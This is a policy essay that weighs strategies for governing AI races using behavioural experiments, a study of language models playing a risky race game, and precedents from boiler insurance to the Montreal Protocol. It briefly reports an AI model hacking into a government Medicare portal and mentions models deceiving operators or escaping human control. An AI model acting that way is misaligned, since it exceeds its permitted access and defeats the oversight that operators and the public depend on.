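Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions, both of which failed. They expected players to be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. They added the 10 per cent pairs later, and those players chose Unsafe significantly more often in a simple comparison. But 69 per cent of them were South African, compared with 23 per cent at the 60 per cent level, and the difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for nationality and other traits.

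The setback works somewhat like a fine or a damages award that bankrupts the winner, so the result is mildly discouraging for liability and regulation by penalties. The game's rules may explain it. Against a rival who always plays Safe, one Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and even at the 90 per cent level it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. A penalty proportional to the amount of cheating does little when the smallest lead wins everything. A rule that took the prize from anybody caught cheating once might work much better, but the experiment did not test one.

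### Copying a rival

With both predictions refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. These findings are exploratory and more likely to be due to chance, because the researchers chose what to test after seeing the data.

The clearest pattern is that players copied their rivals' Unsafe moves. In the most detailed regressions, a rival's Unsafe move in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.61 to 0.64, meaning that the odds of an Unsafe reply were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. This would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to about 65 per cent. However, in a model that gives each pair its own general level of risk-taking, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs rather than reactions from one round to the next.

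The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risk. This effect was barely significant in one of the two most detailed regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was the opposite, and those further ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again.

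If Unsafe moves do provoke Unsafe replies, a believable assurance that the rival will be careful should lead to fewer of both. That gives some support to international deliberation, and to any common rule that developers trust. The support is slight because the players could not talk, make pledges or call in an inspector, so the experiment did not test whether an agreement would stop the escalation.

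Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the human data in *Humans Are More Diverse* and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. This is partly because the rules make Unsafe moves faster, but cutting corners may also be faster in AI development. Anyone who favours the single-winner strategy should therefore worry that the front-runner is ahead because it cut corners.

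### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues also had seven language models play the two-player race, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, while three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, came close to the human rate of 56 per cent, but its sequences of moves looked different from those of humans. The researchers found eleven common patterns of play, though 13 per cent of the sequences, including about half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. Human sequences appeared in all eleven patterns, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two.

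Two small OpenAI models also played in races of three, four and five players. As the number of players rose, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily, and the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players. The results therefore cannot settle whether more competitors mean more danger, as several of the formal models predict.

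A model can also make sensible-looking moves without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but reconstructed the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and worked out the next state only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers did not run these checks on the seven players, which may well do better. Still, the checks show why a researcher cannot infer from a model's moves alone that it was weighing risk against speed.

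Language models cannot stand in for companies in these games, even with better arithmetic, because their behaviour depends heavily on how the experimenter describes them. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very risk-loving raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured taste for risk had almost no relation to their moves. A researcher could therefore make the simulated industry careful or reckless by rewriting a sentence. The models also had no investors, employees or prior dealings with their rivals, and copies of one model vary less than the companies in a real industry. The follow-up is useful for studying the models themselves, but it does not strengthen the case for any of the four strategies.

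### Pledges when the danger line is uncertain

International talks usually produce a shared goal first and national pledges afterwards. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany play a game with the same sequence. Students played in groups of ten, and each could contribute up to 20 chips to a common project. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Each contributed chip paid every group member €0.05. But if the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15.

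Before contributing, each student proposed a group target and pledged an amount. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. Half of the groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. The others knew only that it was between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and that a spinning wheel would determine it afterwards. In half of the groups of each kind, the size of the loss was also uncertain.

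| Threshold | Loss per person | Average target proposed | Average total pledged | Average total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10–20 | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

With a known threshold, 98 per cent of the students gave at least what they had pledged, and in each of the two groups that failed, one person had given much less than promised. With an uncertain threshold, students proposed and pledged more than when it was known, but gave half as much. Sixteen of those 20 groups contributed too little to have any chance of avoiding the disaster, and the other four still faced at least an 80 per cent chance of it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference.

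The payoffs explain the collapse. Suppose the threshold is 150 and the other nine members give 135 chips between them. Giving the last 15 costs a student €6, returns €0.75 and prevents a loss of €15, so it is worthwhile. Now suppose the threshold is uncertain and the group has already given its 100 cheap chips. One more chip costs €1 and lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. The student who gives it gains €0.20, of which €0.15 comes from the lower risk and €0.05 is the usual return. The whole group gains €2, so it should go on to 200, but no single member has a selfish reason to pay. Uncertainty turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma because each member's contribution is no longer decisive, as it is when the threshold is known.

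By the same reasoning, the fear of disaster would be enough if the uncertain range were narrower than about 16 chips, because each chip would then bring its buyer at least €1. In a later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports, in a review of this literature, that people cooperate more when they face even a very uncertain threshold than when they face none.

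AI is much closer to the uncertain version, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could cause a catastrophe. Governments might agree on a limit of their own, such as a cap on the computing power used in training. But exceeding that limit would not itself cause a disaster, so fear alone would not make states respect it. Research into where the real danger begins would help, though perhaps not much until it has narrowed the range considerably.

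The experiment therefore supports international deliberation where the danger is well understood, but is evidence against relying on voluntary pledges where it isn't. It may understate how well talks between a few governments would work, because the students exchanged only numbers, and only once. Barrett and Dannenberg note that communication works best face to face in small groups. For climate change, they recommend changing the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty.

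### Choosing to live under sanctions

In a 2006 experiment, the economists Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach examined whether people would refuse to join an arrangement that can punish them, or leave it at the first opportunity. Gürerk describes the experiment in detail in *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (2007). The 84 participants played 30 rounds in populations of 12. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. Each player then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to their group's shared project. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

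In a group of ten, a player who contributes one token gets back only 0.16, so each individual always earns more by keeping everything. But if all ten contribute everything, each has 32 tokens instead of 20. Players then received 20 more tokens. Those in the group with sanctions could see what each member had contributed and spend these tokens to punish or reward one another. Each token spent either took 3 tokens from another member or gave that member 1.

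At first, only 37 per cent of players chose the group with sanctions. Its generous contributors spent so much on punishing free-riders that the average member earned 38 tokens in the first round, compared with 44 in the other group. From the fifth round on, generous contributors in the group with sanctions earned more than free-riders in the group without them. By the last round, 93 per cent of players had chosen sanctions. Over the whole game, average contributions were 18.3 tokens out of 20 with sanctions and 2.9 without. Members rarely had to punish anyone as the threat of punishment became credible.

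The result has held up fairly well. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. The results from five laboratories met all the criteria for success that the team had set in advance. In Oxford only 64 per cent of players ended up choosing sanctions, and the advantage in earnings was not statistically significant in Oxford or Warsaw. Players showed little of the initial aversion to sanctions seen in the original experiment, and at least half in every laboratory chose sanctions in the first round.

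In further experiments, Gürerk separated punishments from rewards. Groups that could only punish did as well as those that could do both, but cooperation decayed in groups that could only reward. Telling newcomers how earlier groups had done made them quicker to join the punishing group and reduced the early losses. In another version, a team leader chose between rewarding and punishing the other members. Almost all leaders started with rewards, but most eventually switched to punishments, and cooperation under rewards broke down completely.

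These results, the most solid laboratory findings here, favour enforceable rules over voluntary commitments. It is less clear how far they favour regulation by a state, because the participants in the main experiment were equals who punished one another. That looks more like a treaty whose members impose trade restrictions on cheats than a regulator fining a company. The version with a team leader is closer to a regulator, but the leader belonged to the team and shared its work.

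Two features of the main game also made sanctions unusually effective. Members saw every contribution exactly, while an AI developer can hide what it is training. Players who moved to the group without sanctions also did no harm to those who stayed, whereas a developer that moves to a lenient country and causes a catastrophe there would harm the countries with strict rules too. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will come to accept penalties that make them better off, but it does little to show that one country can regulate safely while others do not.

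### From volunteers to companies and states

None of these games has customers, insurers or courts, so they leave the market-based strategy almost untested. They also don't test the single-winner strategy, because nobody helped one player win in order to end a race. The finding about reckless winners is still a warning for supporters of that strategy.

The prize in the race was £2, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave every student an extra €20 so that nobody would lose their own money. People may gamble more freely with such small sums than with a company or a country, but they are also under less pressure. A player who loses the race misses out on about £2, while a company that falls behind may lose its investors and its best engineers. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the percentages should not be assumed to hold for real developers.

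The race game also leaves out the externality, since a setback harms only the winner. Real setbacks could harm others too, so developers who think only of their own losses have less reason for caution, relative to the damage they could do, than the game's players had. But companies and governments deal with each other for years and can consult experts before they decide, which gives them more chances to cooperate than anonymous strangers have in nine rounds.

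In Environment for Development's *Climate negotiations relying on “dangerous” thresholds will not succeed*, Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that real negotiations are more complex than their game but maintain that the basic incentive problem is the same. The comparison is reasonable for incentives but harder to defend for what the players know. Every volunteer in these experiments knew the payoffs and the odds, and in the Magdeburg game, hiding a single number turned near-certain success into near-certain failure. AI developers and governments don't know the probability of a catastrophe, the value of finishing first or how far their rivals have got.

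## Earlier technologies steered by each strategy

The people who steered earlier technologies did not know the odds either. Each of the four strategies has at least one rough precedent. Insurers supervised steam boilers, regulators approved airliners, and the United States built the atomic bomb in a single secret project. Diplomats failed to bring the bomb under international control, but forty years later they did so with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

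### Insurers and steam boilers

In the 1850s, a steam boiler exploded in the United States almost every four days, according to the company history of Munich Re, which now owns the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Many victims had no connection to the business that owned the boiler. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* quotes a report of a factory boiler that burst beside a school and crushed eight children to death.

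Manufacturers in Manchester set up an association in 1854 that sent engineers to inspect its members' boilers. Hartford, which opened in 1866, was the first American company to sell boiler inspection and insurance together. Its founders reasoned that inspections would prevent explosions, and that a company that had to pay for the explosions it failed to prevent would inspect thoroughly.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, a paper for insurers from about 1916, explains how Hartford set its prices. At first, customers paid between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the insured sum each year, depending on the steam pressure. A plant with two boilers and $4,000 of cover might pay $40. By Fitch's time, inspection took about half of all premiums. If Hartford spent $20 of the $40 on inspection, the remaining $20 a year would pay for one total loss at that plant every 200 years,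 before any other expenses. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* reports that Hartford looked after about 2,500 boilers in 1869. If they had all been in such plants, the company could have paid for about six total losses a year, and it would soon have noticed if it was charging too little.

Inspectors also found faults long before they caused explosions. In 1915 they recorded 178,992 defects and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Insurers learned from claims which customers were the worst risks. Sawmill boilers exploded unusually often, partly because their owners neglected them, while boilers at power companies and steelworks caused unusually large losses. Insurers could therefore charge different prices for different risks and tell owners exactly what to repair.

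The effect of insurance on the number of explosions is harder to measure. Hartford reported slight damage to only one boiler in a month of 1869, but owners who paid for inspection were probably more careful than average already. Nationwide, 170 explosions killed 259 people in 1880, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *Steam*, an engineering handbook of the period, gives 198 explosions for 1887 and about the same average for the preceding ten years. The total had not fallen after two decades of voluntary insurance, although the risk per boiler may well have, since American factories were adding boilers quickly.

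Laws eventually covered the boiler owners whom insurers could not reach. In 1869, Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* had called for compulsory inspection and described state supervision as so inefficient that it amounted to almost nothing. According to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, the boiler manufacturers' association adopted Hartford's standards for building boilers in 1889. In 1905, an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state responded with binding rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a national code in 1915, written by a committee that included an insurance engineer. According to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*, most American states later made the code law.

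Locomotive boilers followed a similar course. Most were uninsured, and their safety record was terrible. A few years before Fitch wrote, federal officials took control of their design and inspection, and Fitch saw a noticeable drop in explosions in the latest year or two of statistics. The history of boilers is therefore better evidence for insurance backed by law than for insurance alone.

Even boiler insurers could not price the worst case. Fitch compared predicting a catastrophe from past ones to predicting an earthquake, and recommended the best possible inspection instead. Insurers could still offer coverage because their catastrophes were small. The Brockton explosion and fire destroyed about $250,000 of property, and by 1916 a single policy often covered that much. AI insurers can also learn from small claims, but their worst case could exceed the capital of the whole insurance industry.

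### Regulators and airliners

A new American airliner cannot carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved its design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree on which rules apply. The manufacturer then shows through calculations, ground tests and test flights that the design complies, and receives a type certificate. The FAA separately approves the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Once the aircraft is in service, airlines report defects, independent investigators publish the causes of accidents, and the FAA can order every American operator to repair the aircraft or stop flying it.

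Flying has become much safer under this system and similar ones abroad. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that an airline passenger's risk of death per boarding, worldwide, fell from 1 in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, even though the later period includes both 737 MAX crashes. Regulators deserve only part of the credit, because engines, navigation and flight simulators also improved, and airlines and manufacturers lose customers when their aircraft crash. But published investigations let every airline learn from a rival's accident, and without regulators, companies would have had good reason to keep their mistakes secret.

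The 737 MAX went through this system while Boeing was hurrying to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus aircraft. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to make the changes look minor.

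Congress requires the FAA to delegate part of the certification work to manufacturers, according to Good Morning America. Boeing employees therefore carried out checks on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then, so its rate was about 4 fatal crashes per million flights, some twenty times that of earlier 737s.

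The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* blamed Boeing for the design of the 737 MAX and the FAA for its oversight. It cites an internal Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents doing work delegated by the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fault, if not corrected, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened before the new version was ready.

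Some delegation is hard to avoid, because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's staff did. AI regulators depend on developers' knowledge at least as much, and they have no comparable body of rules built on decades of accident reports. The FAA could ground the MAX and require changes before it flew again, and in 2020 Congress gave the agency more control over the employees who do delegated work, but these corrections came after 346 deaths. Regulators could correct a similar system for AI after limited accidents, but not after an irreversible loss of control.

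### The Manhattan Project

Supporters of a single AI project expect the leader to keep its lead until it is safe to stop, and then to stop. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, is a test of both expectations. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Ord (2022) describes the wartime work as something of a natural experiment, because all five major powers tried to build the bomb. Only the United States, with British and Canadian help, succeeded before the war ended, so concentrating money and talent in one project achieved the first aim of building the bomb before Germany.

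Germany, the rival the United States feared, had already dropped out of the race for a bomb. In June 1942, Hitler decided against a crash programme because German experts thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) still argues that American scientists were right to push for a bomb that year, given how little they knew about the German programme. Their decision to continue once they knew more is harder to explain.

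By the end of 1944, it was evident at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's main laboratory, that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. The physicist Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* that this removed his only reason for being there, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Some of his colleagues shared his doubts but stayed because they wanted to see whether the theory was right, hoped to end the war with Japan sooner, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists there were content to let others decide how to use their work. The laboratory's intelligence chief forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving, so his departure could not start a debate.

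The Manhattan Project had acquired another purpose by March 1944, when its head, General Leslie Groves, remarked over dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

This is strong evidence against assuming that a leader will stop once its original rival is no longer a threat. It is weaker evidence about whether an AI project would pause for safety, because the physicists intended to build a weapon and their country was still fighting Japan. They did investigate whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a danger to the whole world, and ruled it out by calculation before the test. Nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a misaligned AI system.

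The American lead lasted four years. Soviet agents in the project, including the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, so better security might have extended the lead to five or six. It could not have made the lead permanent, because after Hiroshima every government knew that such a weapon was possible.

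An AI developer's lead could be even harder to protect. Soviet engineers who had the American bomb design still needed to find uranium and build reactors, whereas someone who stole an AI model's weights would need only enough chips to run it. The end of the American monopoly also intensified the race, because President Truman responded to the Soviet test by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb.

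Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These analogies have become common in Washington. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons does find the analogy useful as a warning about leaving enormous decisions to one person, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can decide to release a dangerous model.

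But the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading about how AI would cause harm. A nuclear weapon kills people when a leader decides to use it, while much of the harm from an AI model could come from people who misuse it after its release. Gibbons wants to give the government space and time to address these many threats. A state-led AI project might keep its own models secret, but it would do nothing about the models that other companies had already released.

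### The Baruch Plan

The United States also tried to turn its nuclear lead into an international agreement. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, advised by a group that included Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a world authority that would own the materials and facilities needed to make atomic weapons. Any national plant of this kind would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to guess its purpose. The authority would also do advanced research because, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the committee thought a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognize new threats.

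Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. It added that any country that broke the rules would certainly be punished, and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected any limit on the veto and proposed banning nuclear weapons immediately, with enforcement measures to follow only after the ban.

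The order of the steps mattered as much as the veto. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that, under Baruch's plan, countries would set up the control authority before anybody destroyed existing bombs. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while the United States still held the only nuclear weapons, and trust it to give them up later. Gromyko proposed the reverse order, in which the United States would have given up its bombs before anybody could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

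According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, American officials never considered concessions on the overall plan. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that the Soviet Union wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference, and its bomb programme continued throughout the talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed within weeks. A better sequence of steps might not have saved it, since neither government seems to have wanted an agreement enough to accept the risks.

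Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* points out that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to lock in America's advantage, and that China has interpreted recent calls to slow AI similarly. Cooperation on nuclear technology came later, after a series of near misses. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, when five countries already had the bomb.

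### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed to limit a profitable technology, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, stable gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Two chemists had warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the world has stopped making almost all of the ozone-destroying chemicals the treaty covers.

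Substitutes made the treaty much easier to accept. The United States had banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, and manufacturers had found other propellants. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives for other uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements too.

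The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later some products containing them, so non-members lost more of their markets as membership grew. Barrett and Dannenberg recommended this kind of trade restriction for climate change after volunteers in their experiment broke their pledges. The protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members did not have to make cuts while most of the world carried on. From 1990, richer countries helped poorer ones with the costs.

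The negotiators could set an initial limit and correct it later. The treaty required a review of the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority could tighten the cuts for all members without a new round of ratification. In 1990, the members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. AI negotiators could copy this flexibility more easily than any other feature of the treaty, since they also have to act before they know how large the danger is. However, governments accepted majority voting on chemicals they already planned to replace, and they might refuse it for a technology they consider vital to their security.

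In 2018, researchers reported that CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, was declining in the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Others later traced much of the excess emissions to eastern China. Emissions soon fell again. Researchers could detect this violation from air measurements without entering a factory, but secret AI training leaves no such trace in the atmosphere.

The incentives were unusually favourable as well. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* cites an American government estimate that the cuts would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost, even if no other country took part. By contrast, each company in the payoff table for companies A and B loses by taking care alone. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that countries can keep an agreement when their incentives favour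 it, but much weaker evidence that talks can overcome incentives to race.

### Asilomar

Scientists can also agree on precautions before governments act. In 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The group feared that a modified bacterium might spread disease or resistance to antibiotics. Researchers widely observed the pause, although no law required it.

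In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most recombinant DNA experiments, with stricter precautions for those they estimated to be more dangerous. Precautions for risky work included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The group advised against doing the most dangerous experiments with the methods then available. A year later, the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, and it relaxed them as the work turned out to be safer than scientists had feared.

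This is encouraging evidence for pacing, because the pause was short and produced rules that people could follow. How much harm the rules prevented is less clear, since the danger may have been small from the start. The biologists also had little to lose commercially. They worked mainly in universities, one public agency funded much of their research, and Genentech, the first major company to use the technique, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in 2008 that scientists at public institutions should act early on such dangers, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated the research, as they now do in AI.

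### Which conditions AI meets

Famous cases like these are not a fair sample. Suppose that half of 100 agreements to restrain a technology succeed, and that writers retell half of the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Readers will hear about 25 successes and 5 failures, and may conclude that such agreements work 83 per cent of the time. Dramatic failures can also become famous and make the record look worse than it was.

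Less well-known cases add to the doubts about markets and treaties. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades after doctors first warned about it, because the harm was widespread and hard to trace to any one seller. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme after joining it. According to Gibbons, analysts have compared AI with more than fifty things, so people can usually find a precedent for the policy they already favour. The precedents also cannot include a catastrophe that ended civilization, because nobody would have been left to study it.

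The conditions behind each result are therefore more useful than a count of successes. Time may be the hardest condition for AI to meet. The national boiler code came almost fifty years after Hartford was founded, and the Montreal Protocol came thirteen years after the first warning about CFCs. The biologists went from a warning to enforceable rules in only two years, but they had no large industry to restrain. AI accidents have at least begun to attract attention. According to Homeland Security Newswire, news emerged in September 2026 that an OpenAI model had hacked into the Australian government's Medicare portal, after similar incidents over the summer.

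| Condition | Evidence from earlier technologies | Does AI meet it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible accidents | Insurers could count boiler explosions, and investigators could learn from air crashes. | Partly. Break-ins can come to light, but a model that deceives its operators may leave no obvious sign. |
| Few producers | A small number of companies made most CFCs. | Partly. Few companies train the most capable models, but others can copy and modify any model with public weights. |
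| Substitutes | Manufacturers could replace CFCs and still sell refrigerators. | Mostly not. Safer, narrower systems can do some of the work, but do not offer the same commercial or military advantage. |
| Inspectability | Engineers could examine boilers, and scientists could detect CFCs in the air. In 1946, nobody outside could check Soviet laboratories. | Partly. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what a developer is training in them or whether the result is aligned. |
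| Time | Boiler rules took decades and the CFC treaty took thirteen years. | Probably not, if transformative AI arrives within years. |

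## What developers have done under market pressure and voluntary pledges

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have competed for customers, investors and engineers with few legal constraints, and most of their measures against severe risks have been based on voluntary pledges. A few jurisdictions added legal duties late in this period. These years therefore give a rough picture of how the market-based strategy works, though liability has been weak and there has been little insurance.

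The test of market pressure and voluntary pledges is whether companies gave up something for safety when no law made them, such as sales, model performance or part of their lead over rivals. Fixing a fault that would have driven customers away is weak evidence, because any sensible company would do it. A promise is also weak evidence if the company withdraws it once keeping it would require a sacrifice.

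### Scores for the promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to search their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from thieves and insiders, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

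Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30 (83 per cent), and Apple scored lowest, with 4 (13 per cent).

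The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent across three indicators, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Good protection against theft is expensive and customers can't see it, so a market might well neglect it. But companies also have reason to keep their defences secret, and a company that published nothing about them scored zero even if it had strong ones. The pledge also suited several signatories poorly because they hardly develop models of their own.

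High scores are also hard to interpret, because a company could earn points by supporting safety research or education for students, which it might have done anyway and at little cost compared with delaying a product. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done about it and whether they changed anything because of it. Without such reports, the scores measure how much companies disclosed and only loosely reflect what they gave up.

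### The AI Safety Index

A newer scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers Chinese and European companies as well as American ones. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where an A is worth 4 points.

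| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Companies with an F (of nine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | 2 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | 4 |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | 0 |

The companies scored best on sharing information, which takes fairly few resources, and worst on existential safety, meaning their readiness for AI that could escape human control. Customers have good reason to pay for fewer everyday errors, as in Tsoy's model, but one customer gains almost nothing by paying to make a global catastrophe less likely. The grades fit that explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, that nobody yet knows how to control such systems, so even a company that spends generously on safety might get a poor grade.

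A safety framework is a company's published plan for managing severe risks. It usually sets levels of AI ability at which the company will add safeguards. Such plans have become common, with twelve in 2025, but none of the nine companies in the index earned more than a B− for its framework, and five got a D or worse.

The index depends on its reviewers' judgement of which practices matter and, as eWeek points out, does not certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. It is more useful for comparing companies that serve similar customers. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade, so competition has not pushed every American developer towards the same standard.

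### What restraint has cost

Some companies have more clearly given something up. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It may have lost few sales, since few customers want a model for attacking computers, although security teams use such skills to find weaknesses. Moonshot also published the model's weights, which lets users run the model themselves and strip out any safety filter. Leaving the knowledge out of the training data offers better protection than a filter, but somebody with enough data could still teach it to the model.

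Anthropic has held models back several times. In February 2025, its safety team worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The company was under competitive pressure and close to completing a large funding round, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg reporting. It spent almost a week on further tests, decided that the model was less dangerous than feared, and released it. From February to June 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has said that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

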